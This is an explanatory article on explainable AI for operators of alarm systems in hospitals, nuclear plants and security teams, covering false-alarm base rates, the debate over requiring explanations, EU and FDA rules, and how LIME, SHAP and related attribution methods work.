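# Explainable AI for operators in hospitals, industrial plants and cybersecurity teams

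## What is an explanation of an AI alarm, and who reads it?

Explainable AI is a set of techniques for showing people why a machine-learning system produced a given output. Hospitals, industrial plants and cybersecurity teams run detection systems that check X-rays, sensor readings or network traffic and raise an *alarm* when a case seems to need attention. An *operator*, such as a radiologist, maintenance engineer or security analyst, then decides whether to act. The alarm gives the operator the system's conclusion, and an explanation adds some account of the reasons for it.

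Researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation. In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, Hildt (2025) broadly describes explainability as letting users understand how a technology arrives at its predictions, but acknowledges that explainability, interpretability and transparency all lack firm definitions. Claims about the benefits of explanations are equally imprecise. An explanation may please an operator, improve their understanding of the model, or help them make better decisions, but none of these effects guarantees the others.

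### Three alarms

A family doctor might order a chest X-ray for a patient with a cough. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at five English hospital trusts in which software checked every image for 29 kinds of abnormality. The person reporting the X-ray could open both the original and a copy on which the software had marked the suspicious region and labelled the finding (*Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*).

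The person reading an X-ray has time to think. English guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and the median wait for an X-ray report in the trial was between 34 and 47 hours. Missing a cancer can delay diagnosis by much longer. Among patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 38 days when both the human reader and the software had found something abnormal, and 177 days when both had found nothing. Some of that gap probably reflects cancers too faint for anyone to see, so it overstates the delay caused by a careless reading, but it gives a rough idea of the scale.

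A false alarm can lead to an unnecessary CT scan, which exposes the patient to radiation, causes worry and takes up scanner time. In *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023) tested an older product on 5,722 X-rays from Sheffield. They calculated that following up every flag with CT would mean 999 scans, compared with 171 if doctors followed the radiologists' reports. The things the software mistook for nodules included the end of a rib, a nipple and a pacemaker.

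*Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes software for the pumps that circulate cooling water at two nuclear plant sites. Sensors record temperature and vibration on each pump motor. For a pump alarm, the engineer sees a diagnosis, a forecast of the readings, a score for how much each reading contributed, and a plot of the current value against past ones. The readings also appear alongside the operating log, since a sudden swing may mean only that someone switched a pump off.

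Mistakes with this equipment affect money more than safety. Idaho National Laboratory (2021) classes the cooling-water system as not safety-related but important to how much power the plant can generate, so a missed fault can mean an unplanned shutdown or reduced output. A false alarm sends a crew to inspect a healthy machine. Other industrial sites face greater danger and have less time to respond. *Explainable AI* (2021) describes an oil refinery whose staff need 20 to 30 minutes' warning before a furnace floods and possibly explodes.

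Network attacks can move even faster. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker got into a misconfigured database server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. By 03:44 the attacker had downloaded three files to it, at least one of them malicious, and the server was soon scanning outside machines and trying to log in to them. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed the incident in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* using records from the center's security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's networks. Each alarm from the SOC's network monitor contains little more than a time, the addresses involved and a category such as "host scan".

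The time an analyst has depends on the attacker. Most of the attacks that *SherAgent* (2026) examined ended within four hours, though a few lasted up to a month. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites an IBM estimate that the average data breach costs $4.88 million. A single false alarm takes up only an analyst's attention, but false alarms are a problem because there are so many of them.

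### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 events, of which 10 are real problems. It catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100. The operator receives about 109 alarms, and only about 8% of them are real.

Nothing has gone wrong with the detector here. The 1% error rate looks small, but it applies to 999 events out of every thousand. If *p* is the share of events that are real (the base rate), *s* the share of real events that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags, Bayes' theorem gives

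$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

When *p* is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on *f*. In the example, a perfect catch rate would raise that share only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false-flag rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. The absence of an alarm is fairly trustworthy, since only one of the roughly 9,900 unflagged events is a real problem.

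Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), using a hypothetical small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them affected by intrusions. Hospital data from this decade show the same pattern. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), Bramley, Sharman and colleagues ran X-ray software silently over 13,802 referrals in Greater Manchester at several settings. Their figures are estimates, because they assumed that 1% of those patients had a visible cancer and did not confirm each case. Maiter and colleagues could check their results against actual diagnoses.

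| Detector | Base rate | Real cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| Axelsson, very strict detector | 0.002% | 100% | 0.001% | 67% |
| Axelsson, looser detector | 0.002% | 100% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Bramley and colleagues, 18 findings trigger an alarm | 1% | 90.8% | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| Bramley and colleagues, 41 findings trigger an alarm | 1% | 97.3% | 37.3% | 2.6% |
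| Maiter and colleagues, software | 1.6% | 60.9% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Maiter and colleagues, radiologists' reports | 1.6% | 66.3% | 2.0% | 35.7% |

The Manchester team could catch more cancers by letting more kinds of finding trigger an alarm, but the share of alarms that were correct fell by more than two thirds. In Sheffield, the radiologists and the software caught similar shares of the cancers, but the radiologists' alarms were six times as likely to be right as the software's because the radiologists flagged far fewer healthy people.

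Better software has not eliminated false alarms. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three programs on Japanese screening X-rays. All three found more suspicious lesions than the human first readers did, but they also averaged between 0.065 and 0.147 false marks per normal X-ray, compared with 0.002 for the humans.

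Security teams face the most lopsided ratio of alarms to real incidents. The Illinois SOC, a team of nine, received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alarms a day, and Yang and colleagues could tie about one in ten thousand to a successful attack. From 2020, an automatic router handled some of these alarms without human help. Counts taken later in the process are much smaller. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports a median of around 100 alarms a day per organisation.

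Many of these alarms correctly detect real events. In *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, security staff said that most of what they call false positives are "benign triggers", alarms set off by an event that has a legitimate explanation. In Illinois, benign triggers made up 49% of alarms, and failed attacks made up at least another 27%. That SOC's monitor used written rules, so analysts could in principle know exactly why each alarm had gone off. They still had to find out whether it mattered, which depended on facts about the organisation that no explanation of the detector could supply. In a power plant, the log entry about the switched-off pump supplies this kind of fact.

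The number of alarms also limits how long anyone can spend reading an explanation. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an "alarm flood", a rate too high for an operator to manage. At that pace, an operator has less than a minute for each alarm, including its explanation. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an industry benchmark of one alarm every ten minutes for steady running. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, says staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion there.

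### Terms for models and explanations

A *black-box model* is one that a person cannot inspect to see how it gets from input to output. The neural networks in X-ray software are the standard example. An engineer can print out every number inside one and still not know why it flagged a rib. An *interpretable model* is simple or structured enough that its workings serve as the explanation. A short decision tree for monitoring pumps would be interpretable, because an engineer could trace which temperature limit the reading had crossed.

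A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate procedure run on a model after training. Hildt describes a project in which three neural networks sorted brain scans by stage of dementia, and a second program identified the brain regions that contributed to each result. The regions only partly overlapped between networks.

Explanations also differ in scope. A *local explanation* covers one output ("this pump's alarm came mainly from its high temperature difference"), while a *global explanation* covers the model's behaviour as a whole ("across all pumps, temperature difference affects alarms more than vibration does").

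*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did, and *plausibility* is how convincing it looks to a person. An explanation can have either one without the other. For example, an X-ray program might react to a pacemaker. An explanation that highlights the pacemaker would be faithful, even though it looks absurd. Highlighting a nearby shadow in the lung would look sensible but be wrong about what the program reacted to.

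By these definitions, the mark on an X-ray is a borderline case. It helps by showing the reader where to look, and reporters in the English trial said they could dismiss most false finds quickly. But the location is part of the detector's output and gives no reason for it. One of the Japanese programs, trained to find several kinds of lung abnormality, drew a red box without naming the kind it had found. The Manchester software has a mode that only moves an X-ray up the queue, without marking it.

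### Terms for the operator's mistakes

*Overreliance* means following the system when it is wrong. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* cites an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which radiologists raised more false alarms when the AI gave them an incorrect result. Such errors can come from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount the evidence against it. For example, an analyst might see odd traffic but close the case because the tool rated it "low severity". Ndichu and colleagues list overreliance on severity scores among the habits that tired security analysts fall into, and note that a skilled attacker can exploit it.

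*Underreliance* is rejecting the system when it is right. In Copenhagen, researchers tested software that monitored emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, the software had recognised more cases than dispatchers did, and sooner. In a randomised trial, though, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers working without them. The software gave no reasons for its alerts, and Hildt thinks this could have played an essential part. The evidence for this is thin, since nobody has studied why the dispatchers held back, and the tool also produced a fairly high number of false alerts. Ignoring a tool that is often wrong can be reasonable, even though it means missing the alerts that are correct.

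### Who reads the explanation

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how users respond to explanations. It stresses that an explanation works only if it suits the person receiving it, and it sorts explanations partly by the question they answer: why this result, why not another, what if the input changed, or how to get a different outcome. For detection systems, four kinds of reader matter.

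The operator needs to know whether this alarm is real and what to do next. The explanation should be local, short enough to read in the time available, and tied closely enough to the evidence that the operator can check it against the X-ray, the pump's history or the network log.

The model's developer wants to know what the model has learned and where it goes wrong, and has to look at many cases together to find out. Maiter and colleagues reviewed the locations of the 943 false alarms in Sheffield and found that the software had mistaken normal anatomy for disease in 70% of them. That finding helps little with any single patient, but it suggests to a developer that the training images had too little variety among healthy chests.

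A manager or auditor asks whether the system is fit to use, with what settings, and who is accountable for its results, sometimes because the law requires an answer. The Manchester hospitals had to choose in advance which findings would move an X-ray up the queue. A spreadsheet helped them decide by showing how many cancers each choice would catch and how much urgent work it would create, which an explanation of a single X-ray could not have shown.

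An alarm also affects people other than the operator, such as a patient called back for a scan or an employee whose account the security team has locked. They want to know why this happened to them and what they can do about it. They can seldom learn that from a list of sensor scores or image regions, so in practice an operator has to understand the explanation first and then pass it on to them.

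## Why do hospitals, plants and security teams ask for explanations?

Organisations tend to give several reasons at once for wanting explanations. Hildt lists many from the medical literature, including bias detection, better decisions, trust, patient autonomy and liability. Across hospitals, plants and security teams, most of the reasons fall under five claims: explanations let operators catch the model's errors, point to the cause of a problem, help developers find faults, support accountability, and make people willing to use the system. Any one of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

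### Five claims and how to test them

The most ambitious claim is that operators can use explanations to catch the model's mistakes. For example, a radiologist who learns that the software reacted to a pacemaker can dismiss the alarm at once. Testing this claim requires an *AI-only comparison*, in which one group sees the AI's output with an explanation and another sees the same output without it. A comparison group with no AI would not work, because the output alone might account for any difference. The AI must also be wrong in some of the test cases. Researchers have to count both the false alarms that operators dismiss and the real ones they dismiss by mistake, because an explanation that simply made operators more suspicious would increase both.

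An operator who receives a correct alarm still has to find out what to fix. In *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption*, Agarwal, Walker and colleagues (2022) studied the diagnosis of waterbox fouling, a build-up of debris in the cooling-water system of a nuclear plant. An engineer who knows which readings drove the alarm might send a crew to clean the waterbox instead of opening the motor. Explanations would be shown to help if crews started the right job sooner and found the fault where the explanation indicated. The second measurement matters because an input can affect the model's output without being related to the fault. In the cooling-water data, one motor temperature was higher in summer and lower in winter, so a high reading might only reflect the season.

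To test whether explanations help developers, researchers can plant a known fault in a model and see whether developers given explanations find it more often than developers given only a list of the model's errors. The comparison group needs the list because error lists can be quite informative, as Maiter and colleagues' review of the false alarms in Sheffield showed.

Accountability matters after something has gone wrong. If a hospital misses a cancer, investigators want to know whether the software failed, the doctor ignored its output, or the hospital chose a bad setting. In a fair test of whether explanations help, investigators would receive records of failures whose causes the researchers already know, some with stored explanations and some without, and the researchers would compare how often they identify the right cause. A convincing but unfaithful explanation could lead investigators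 to blame the wrong party.

The last claim is that people will use a system if they can see the reasons for its output. Agarwal and colleagues call explainability and trustworthiness critical to AI adoption by engineers and regulators across the nuclear industry. Hildt reports that, after the Copenhagen trial of cardiac-arrest alerts, Amann and colleagues suggested that explanations could raise both trust and compliance. A good test of this would give explanations to some teams at random and track how often each team acts on the alarms over several months. A survey in which staff say they like the explanations would be weak evidence.

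Encouraging adoption can also conflict with catching errors. An explanation that persuades operators to follow more alarms helps if they were ignoring good ones, but hurts if the extra alarms are false. Compliance rises in both cases, so measuring it alone doesn't show whether the explanation helped.

### The case against requiring explanations

The philosopher Alex London objects in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone worked out its mechanism, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of how it works. Evidence that patients do better on the drugs justifies these prescriptions, and London sees no reason to hold software to a stricter standard.

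London also argues that explanations have a poor record in medicine, because theories of disease are often incomplete or wrong. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that such beats lead to sudden death. A large randomised trial found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. If a reasonable explanation can support a harmful treatment, a hospital that rejects an accurate black-box model for a less accurate one it can understand may be giving up correct diagnoses for little benefit. London instead proposes that regulators restrict each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

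Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam criticise explanations of individual patients' results in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, published in the *Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. Suppose a program flags pneumonia and a *heatmap*, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image mattered most, highlights one area of the lung. The heatmap does not show whether the program relied on the texture of the tissue, a flaw in the image or something else in that area. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the program relied on whatever the doctor would have looked for.

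Their other main objection is that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model and can itself be wrong. A doctor who doubts the model's diagnosis then has a second uncertain output to assess, and no good way to tell whether it is accurate for that patient. So Ghassemi and colleagues do not think current methods can justify individual decisions, and they warn against requiring explanations for clinical use. They would rather see models thoroughly validated on many patients, including patients from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. They accept that explanations can help developers and auditors study a model's behaviour across many cases, so their critique mostly does not apply to the claim about finding faults.

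### Replies to the critics

One reply is that validation measures average performance, while the operator has to decide about a single alarm. A hospital can learn from testing roughly what share of alarms will be correct, but not which ones. Hildt argues, in a related point about autonomy, that a person with nothing but a black-box output can only choose whether to rely on it, which is a poor basis for an informed decision.

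This shows why an operator would want more than an accuracy figure, but it doesn't show that an explanation provides the missing information. The radiologist could also examine the X-ray more closely. The reply works only if the explanation contains some information about whether this particular alarm is right, and Ghassemi and colleagues doubt that current methods provide any. Experiments can settle that question, which is why the AI-only comparison matters so much.

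The comparison with drugs also has limits. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, but a detector's accuracy can change when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts seeing different patients. Staff might learn from an explanation that the detector is relying on a pattern that no longer holds. London could answer that hospitals should test the detector repeatedly, and this is probably the more dependable safeguard where they learn the true diagnoses fairly quickly.

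Validation is harder outside medicine, though. Agarwal and colleagues note that plants have plenty of data from normal running but little from failing equipment, which leaves few real failures to test a detector on. Real-world testing is also scarce in security, where Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of alarm screening and found that only a small subset had tested their systems in production or in the field. The advice to "validate it instead" is reasonable for a chest X-ray program with thousands of confirmed diagnoses, but much less useful to an engineer whose pump has failed twice in ten years. The shortage of failures also makes explanations hard to check, so the engineer cannot simply trust those instead.

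The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin accepts much of the criticism of post-hoc explanations but concludes that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Hildt thinks that the wider dispute remains unresolved partly because there is so little empirical data, and that the answer will differ from tool to tool.

### What European law requires for operators

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires makers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must state the system's purpose, tested accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", describe its ability to provide information that helps explain an output. The article requires usable information but does not prescribe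 a technique, such as a heatmap or a score for each input.

A separate provision, *Article 14*, covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's text, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or ignore it. The article mentions "interpretation tools and methods" to take into account, again without naming any. It also requires makers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether awareness is enough, and whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly.

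Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on the kind of system.

| Kind of high-risk system | When Articles 13 and 14 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as classifying emergency calls or protecting the safety of electricity and gas supply | 2 December 2027 |
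| AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Not directly; matching requirements in machinery law must apply by 2 August 2028 |

Many detection systems will fall outside these rules. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a "safety component", and software meant only to improve performance or efficiency no longer counts as serving a safety function. A pump monitor whose failures cost money but endanger no one would probably not be covered. Most SOC tools should also fall outside the rules, because Recital 55 of the Act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

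Makers can also keep selling an older model without meeting the new duties if they lawfully sold at least one unit of it before the relevant date and do not change the design significantly (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). A private clinic could therefore buy today's X-ray software in 2029 without getting the information that Article 13 requires. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit the duties for medical devices where existing product law already gives equivalent protection.

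### What the people affected can demand

The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives a right to the people affected by a decision, not to operators. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. A caller whose emergency the Copenhagen software misjudged might be able to use it. A patient recalled by a hospital after an X-ray generally could not, because X-ray software becomes high-risk through medical-device law rather than Annex III.

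Article 86 took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the rules that define which Annex III systems are high-risk do not start until 2 December 2027, so the right probably has little practical effect before then. AlgoSoc argues that its effect may stay limited after that, because European data-protection law already contains a similar right.

The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified that older right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), such a firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" clearly enough for the customer to see which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. It could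 be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A firm that cites trade secrets cannot refuse outright but must let a regulator or court weigh the competing interests.

The words "actually applied" suggest that a plausible explanation would not be enough if it misdescribed what the system did. The ruling concerns automated decisions, however, and most alarms go to a person who decides. An earlier judgment, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, treated a score as an automated decision when a third party relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a security team that locked employees' accounts whenever a tool recommended it might owe those employees an explanation.

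### American medical rules, and rules for plants

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's current *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software must meet four criteria to qualify. The last, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let a healthcare professional independently review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them.

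The review requirement therefore applies only to medical AI seeking the exemption. A maker whose software doesn't meet the requirement can still seek to sell it as a regulated device. Software that interprets medical images will probably be regulated anyway, as the National Law Review points out, so even an excellent explanation would not exempt software that reads X-rays.

Urgency can also rule out the exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA now considers time pressure under the review criterion, reasoning that software for time-critical decisions may not allow an independent review. The agency has not defined "time-critical". Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes one of the agency's examples of regulated software, which predicts the risk of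 a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

For software that does seek the exemption, the FDA recommends a plain-language account, according to a summary by the CITI Program, a provider of research training. The account should cover the inputs, the general method, the data behind the model, the results of clinical validation and the known limitations, along with the patient-specific factors behind an output. The FDA is again asking for information, much of it the validation evidence that London and Ghassemi wanted, and it leaves the choice of technique open.

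The closest counterpart in industrial safety is the European machinery law. The Commission must add requirements for AI safety components that reflect the AI Act's rules on transparency and human oversight, but it has until August 2028 to bring them into effect. The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI in 2024 that offers principles but no binding duties. Agarwal and colleagues consider explainability critical to regulatory adoption, but this is likewise a research team's judgement about what regulators will want.

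## How do techniques that score each input work?

*Feature attribution* is a common explainable AI technique that gives every input a score for how much it contributed to an output. The inputs might be a pump's sensor readings, a patient's laboratory values or the pixels of an X-ray. For an X-ray, the software usually draws the scores as a heatmap.

A score only makes sense as a comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who blame an outcome on a cause have in mind what would have happened without it. Most models cannot run with a sensor missing, so each technique needs a substitute value for the missing reading. Sarpong and Commey (2026) compare the main techniques in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them depend on choices like this substitute value, which users rarely see.

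### A pump with two sensors

Suppose a model estimates a pump's risk of failure at 0.70, and an engineer wants to know how much of that comes from vibration and how much from temperature. The engineer can replace either reading with a reference value from a healthy pump and run the model again.

| Vibration | Temperature | Failure risk |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Healthy | 0.10 |
| Actual | Healthy | 0.40 |
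| Healthy | Actual | 0.20 |
| Actual | Actual | 0.70 |

The two scores should add up to 0.60, the rise in risk from 0.10 to 0.70. If the engineer starts from the healthy pump and adds one actual reading at a time, vibration raises the risk by 0.30 and temperature by 0.10, for a total of 0.40. If the engineer starts from the alarm and resets one reading at a time, the risk drops by 0.50 for vibration and 0.30 for temperature, for a total of 0.80. The two readings together add 0.20 that neither adds alone, and the first method leaves this out while the second counts it twice. Techniques differ largely in how they divide this shared part between the inputs.

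### LIME: a simple formula for one case

A complicated model may behave quite simply if you look only at cases close to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) on this idea. It works in five steps:

1. Divide the case into parts a person can recognise, such as sensor readings, words, or patches of similar pixels.
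2. Make many altered copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts switched off.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a simple linear formula to the weighted results, using only a few of the parts. The number in front of each part is its score.

In symbols, LIME looks for the formula *g* that minimises

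$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the original case, and *z* is an altered copy. *D* measures the distance between *x* and *z*, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term Ω penalises complicated formulas; Ribeiro and colleagues simply cap the number of parts.

For the pump, "switching off" a reading can mean setting it to its healthy value. Suppose the actual case has a weight of 1, each case with one reading set to healthy has ½, and the case with both set to healthy has ¼. The best-fitting formula then gives vibration a score of 0.43 and temperature 0.23, and estimates the pump's risk at 0.68, slightly below the model's 0.70. Weighting all four cases equally would give scores of 0.40 and 0.20, while a very small σ would move them towards 0.50 and 0.30. The model and the pump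 are the same each time, so the differences come entirely from the weighting, which someone had to choose.

LIME needs only the model's outputs, so a hospital or plant could use it on a product whose inner workings the supplier keeps secret. If the model behaves erratically even for inputs close to the one being explained, no simple formula will fit it well, but LIME can measure the fit and report it to the user. What LIME can find also depends on how the input is divided into parts. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The colour is spread over the whole picture, so scores for separate patches cannot explain the label.

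### Shapley values: averaging over every order

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. When the method is applied to a model, the inputs are the players and the rise in the output is the winnings. Starting from the reference values, the method switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time and credits each input with the resulting change in the output. Because the credit depends on the order, the method averages it over every possible order.

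| Order | Credit to vibration | Credit to temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration first | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
| Temperature first | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The averages sum to 0.60, exactly the rise that needed explaining. For any number of inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\Big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big]$$

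*N* is the set of all inputs, and *d* is the number of inputs. *S* is a group of inputs that does not include *i*, and |*S*| is its size. *v*(*S*) is the output when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the rest have their reference values, so the square brackets contain the change in output from adding *i* to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, which is always ½ for two sensors.

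If we add a third sensor, for flow rate, that never changes the model's output, every square bracket for it is zero. Its score is therefore 0, and the other two scores stay the same. This zero means only that the flow reading made no difference to the model, so something could still be badly wrong with the flow.

Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the credit meets four requirements. The scores must sum to the total, interchangeable inputs must get equal scores, an input that never matters must get zero, and the scores for a sum of two models must be the sum of their separate scores. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, and the pump example illustrates it. The 0.60 rise splits into 0.30 that needs only the actual vibration, 0.10 that needs only the actual temperature, and 0.20 that appears only when both are present. Temperature never affects the first piece, so vibration gets all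 of it. Likewise, temperature gets all of the second. The two sensors are interchangeable in the third piece, so they share it equally. Adding up the pieces gives vibration 0.40 and temperature 0.20.

This proof establishes how to divide a given rise, but someone still has to choose which rise to explain. Suppose the engineer compares the pump with its readings from last week, when it was already vibrating this much but its temperature was normal. The model's output for those readings is 0.40, so the rise is now 0.30, and temperature accounts for all of it. Both answers are valid, because the healthy reference helps explain why this pump is in danger, while last week's helps explain what has changed.

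### How SHAP makes the calculation affordable

Each extra sensor doubles the number of combinations to try, so twenty sensors have more than a million. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at roughly twenty sensors. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) divides these methods into those that work on any model and those that use the structure of a particular kind of model.

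SHAP usually replaces a missing reading with many values from past data, rather than a single healthy one, and averages the model's outputs. Researchers disagree about which past values to use. One option is to draw them without regard to the other readings. This keeps the score at zero for a sensor the model ignores, but it can produce impossible combinations, such as a cold pump that is shaking violently. The other option is to draw only values that plausibly go with the readings already in place. This keeps the combinations realistic, but a sensor the model ignores can get a nonzero score because it tends to rise and fall with one the model uses.

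The simplest estimate that works on any model uses a random sample of orders instead of all of them. Quadrupling the sample roughly halves the typical error. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, needs fewer runs of the model for similar accuracy. It fits a linear formula as LIME does, but replaces LIME's closeness weights with

$$\text{weight} = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

where *k* is the number of inputs at their actual values. The weight is infinite when *k* is 0 or *d*, so the formula has to match the model exactly at the reference case and at the actual case. For the pump, this forces the two scores to sum to 0.60. The two mixed cases suggest 0.30 for vibration and 0.10 for temperature, which falls 0.20 short. The best fit divides the shortfall equally, giving 0.40 and 0.20 again.

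The calculation is much faster for models built from decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether vibration exceeds some limit, and ends at a "leaf" that holds a number. Popular tree models add up the numbers from hundreds of trees. A leaf reached after six tests depends on at most six inputs, even if the plant has 500 sensors, so most combinations of inputs make no difference to it.

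*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes Tree SHAP, which takes advantage of this. The method moves down each tree and tracks what proportion of all combinations would reach each leaf, instead of running the model on each combination. It tallies combinations of different sizes separately because the Shapley formula weights them differently. It then adds up the trees' scores to get the scores for the whole model. The amount of computation grows in proportion to *TLD*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the number of leaves per tree and *D* the depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of six, *TLD*² is about 230,000, whereas 40 sensors have about a trillion combinations.

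The time saved matters most when explaining a whole dataset. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated that methods that work on any model would have taken almost two days of processor time to explain predictions for 10,745 visits by kidney patients, with 333 inputs per visit. The results would still have contained sampling error, which Tree SHAP avoids. They also report using tree scores to monitor a model deployed in a hospital, by finding which inputs were making its performance worse over time.

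*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) has since introduced a faster method. If the pump's temperature takes its actual value with probability *p*, vibration adds 0.30 + 0.20*p* to the risk on average. Averaging this over every *p* from 0 to 1 gives vibration's Shapley value of 0.40. For real trees, the paper reports that checking eight values of *p* was accurate enough, however deep the tree. On 12 test models, the program ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as Tree SHAP on ordinary processors, and it is now part of XGBoost, a widely used library for tree models.

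Both programs fill in a missing reading using the share of training cases that took each branch. This is a weakness because two trees that always give the same output can get different scores if they apply their tests in a different order.

### Scores from an autoencoder

Recorded failures are scarce in plants, so many detectors there learn only what normal operation looks like. One popular design is the *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses a set of sensor readings and then tries to reproduce them. Engineers train it on normal data, so it learns how the readings usually relate to each other. When the plant behaves abnormally, the network tends to produce readings closer to normal, and the difference between these and the actual readings is the anomaly score.

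The same gap also provides the explanation. If $x_{i,t}$ is the reading of sensor *i* at time *t* and $\hat{x}_{i,t}$ is the network's reconstruction, one common way to calculate the sensor's share of the anomaly is

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\sum_t (x_{i,t} - \hat{x}_{i,t})^2}{\sum_j \sum_t (x_{j,t} - \hat{x}_{j,t})^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of one sensor's errors over the period of the alarm, and the denominator is the sum for all the sensors. If a mill's motor current has a total error of 6, its bearing temperature 3 and its air flow 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The engineers have to put the sensors on comparable scales first, or a sensor whose readings are large numbers would dominate the total.

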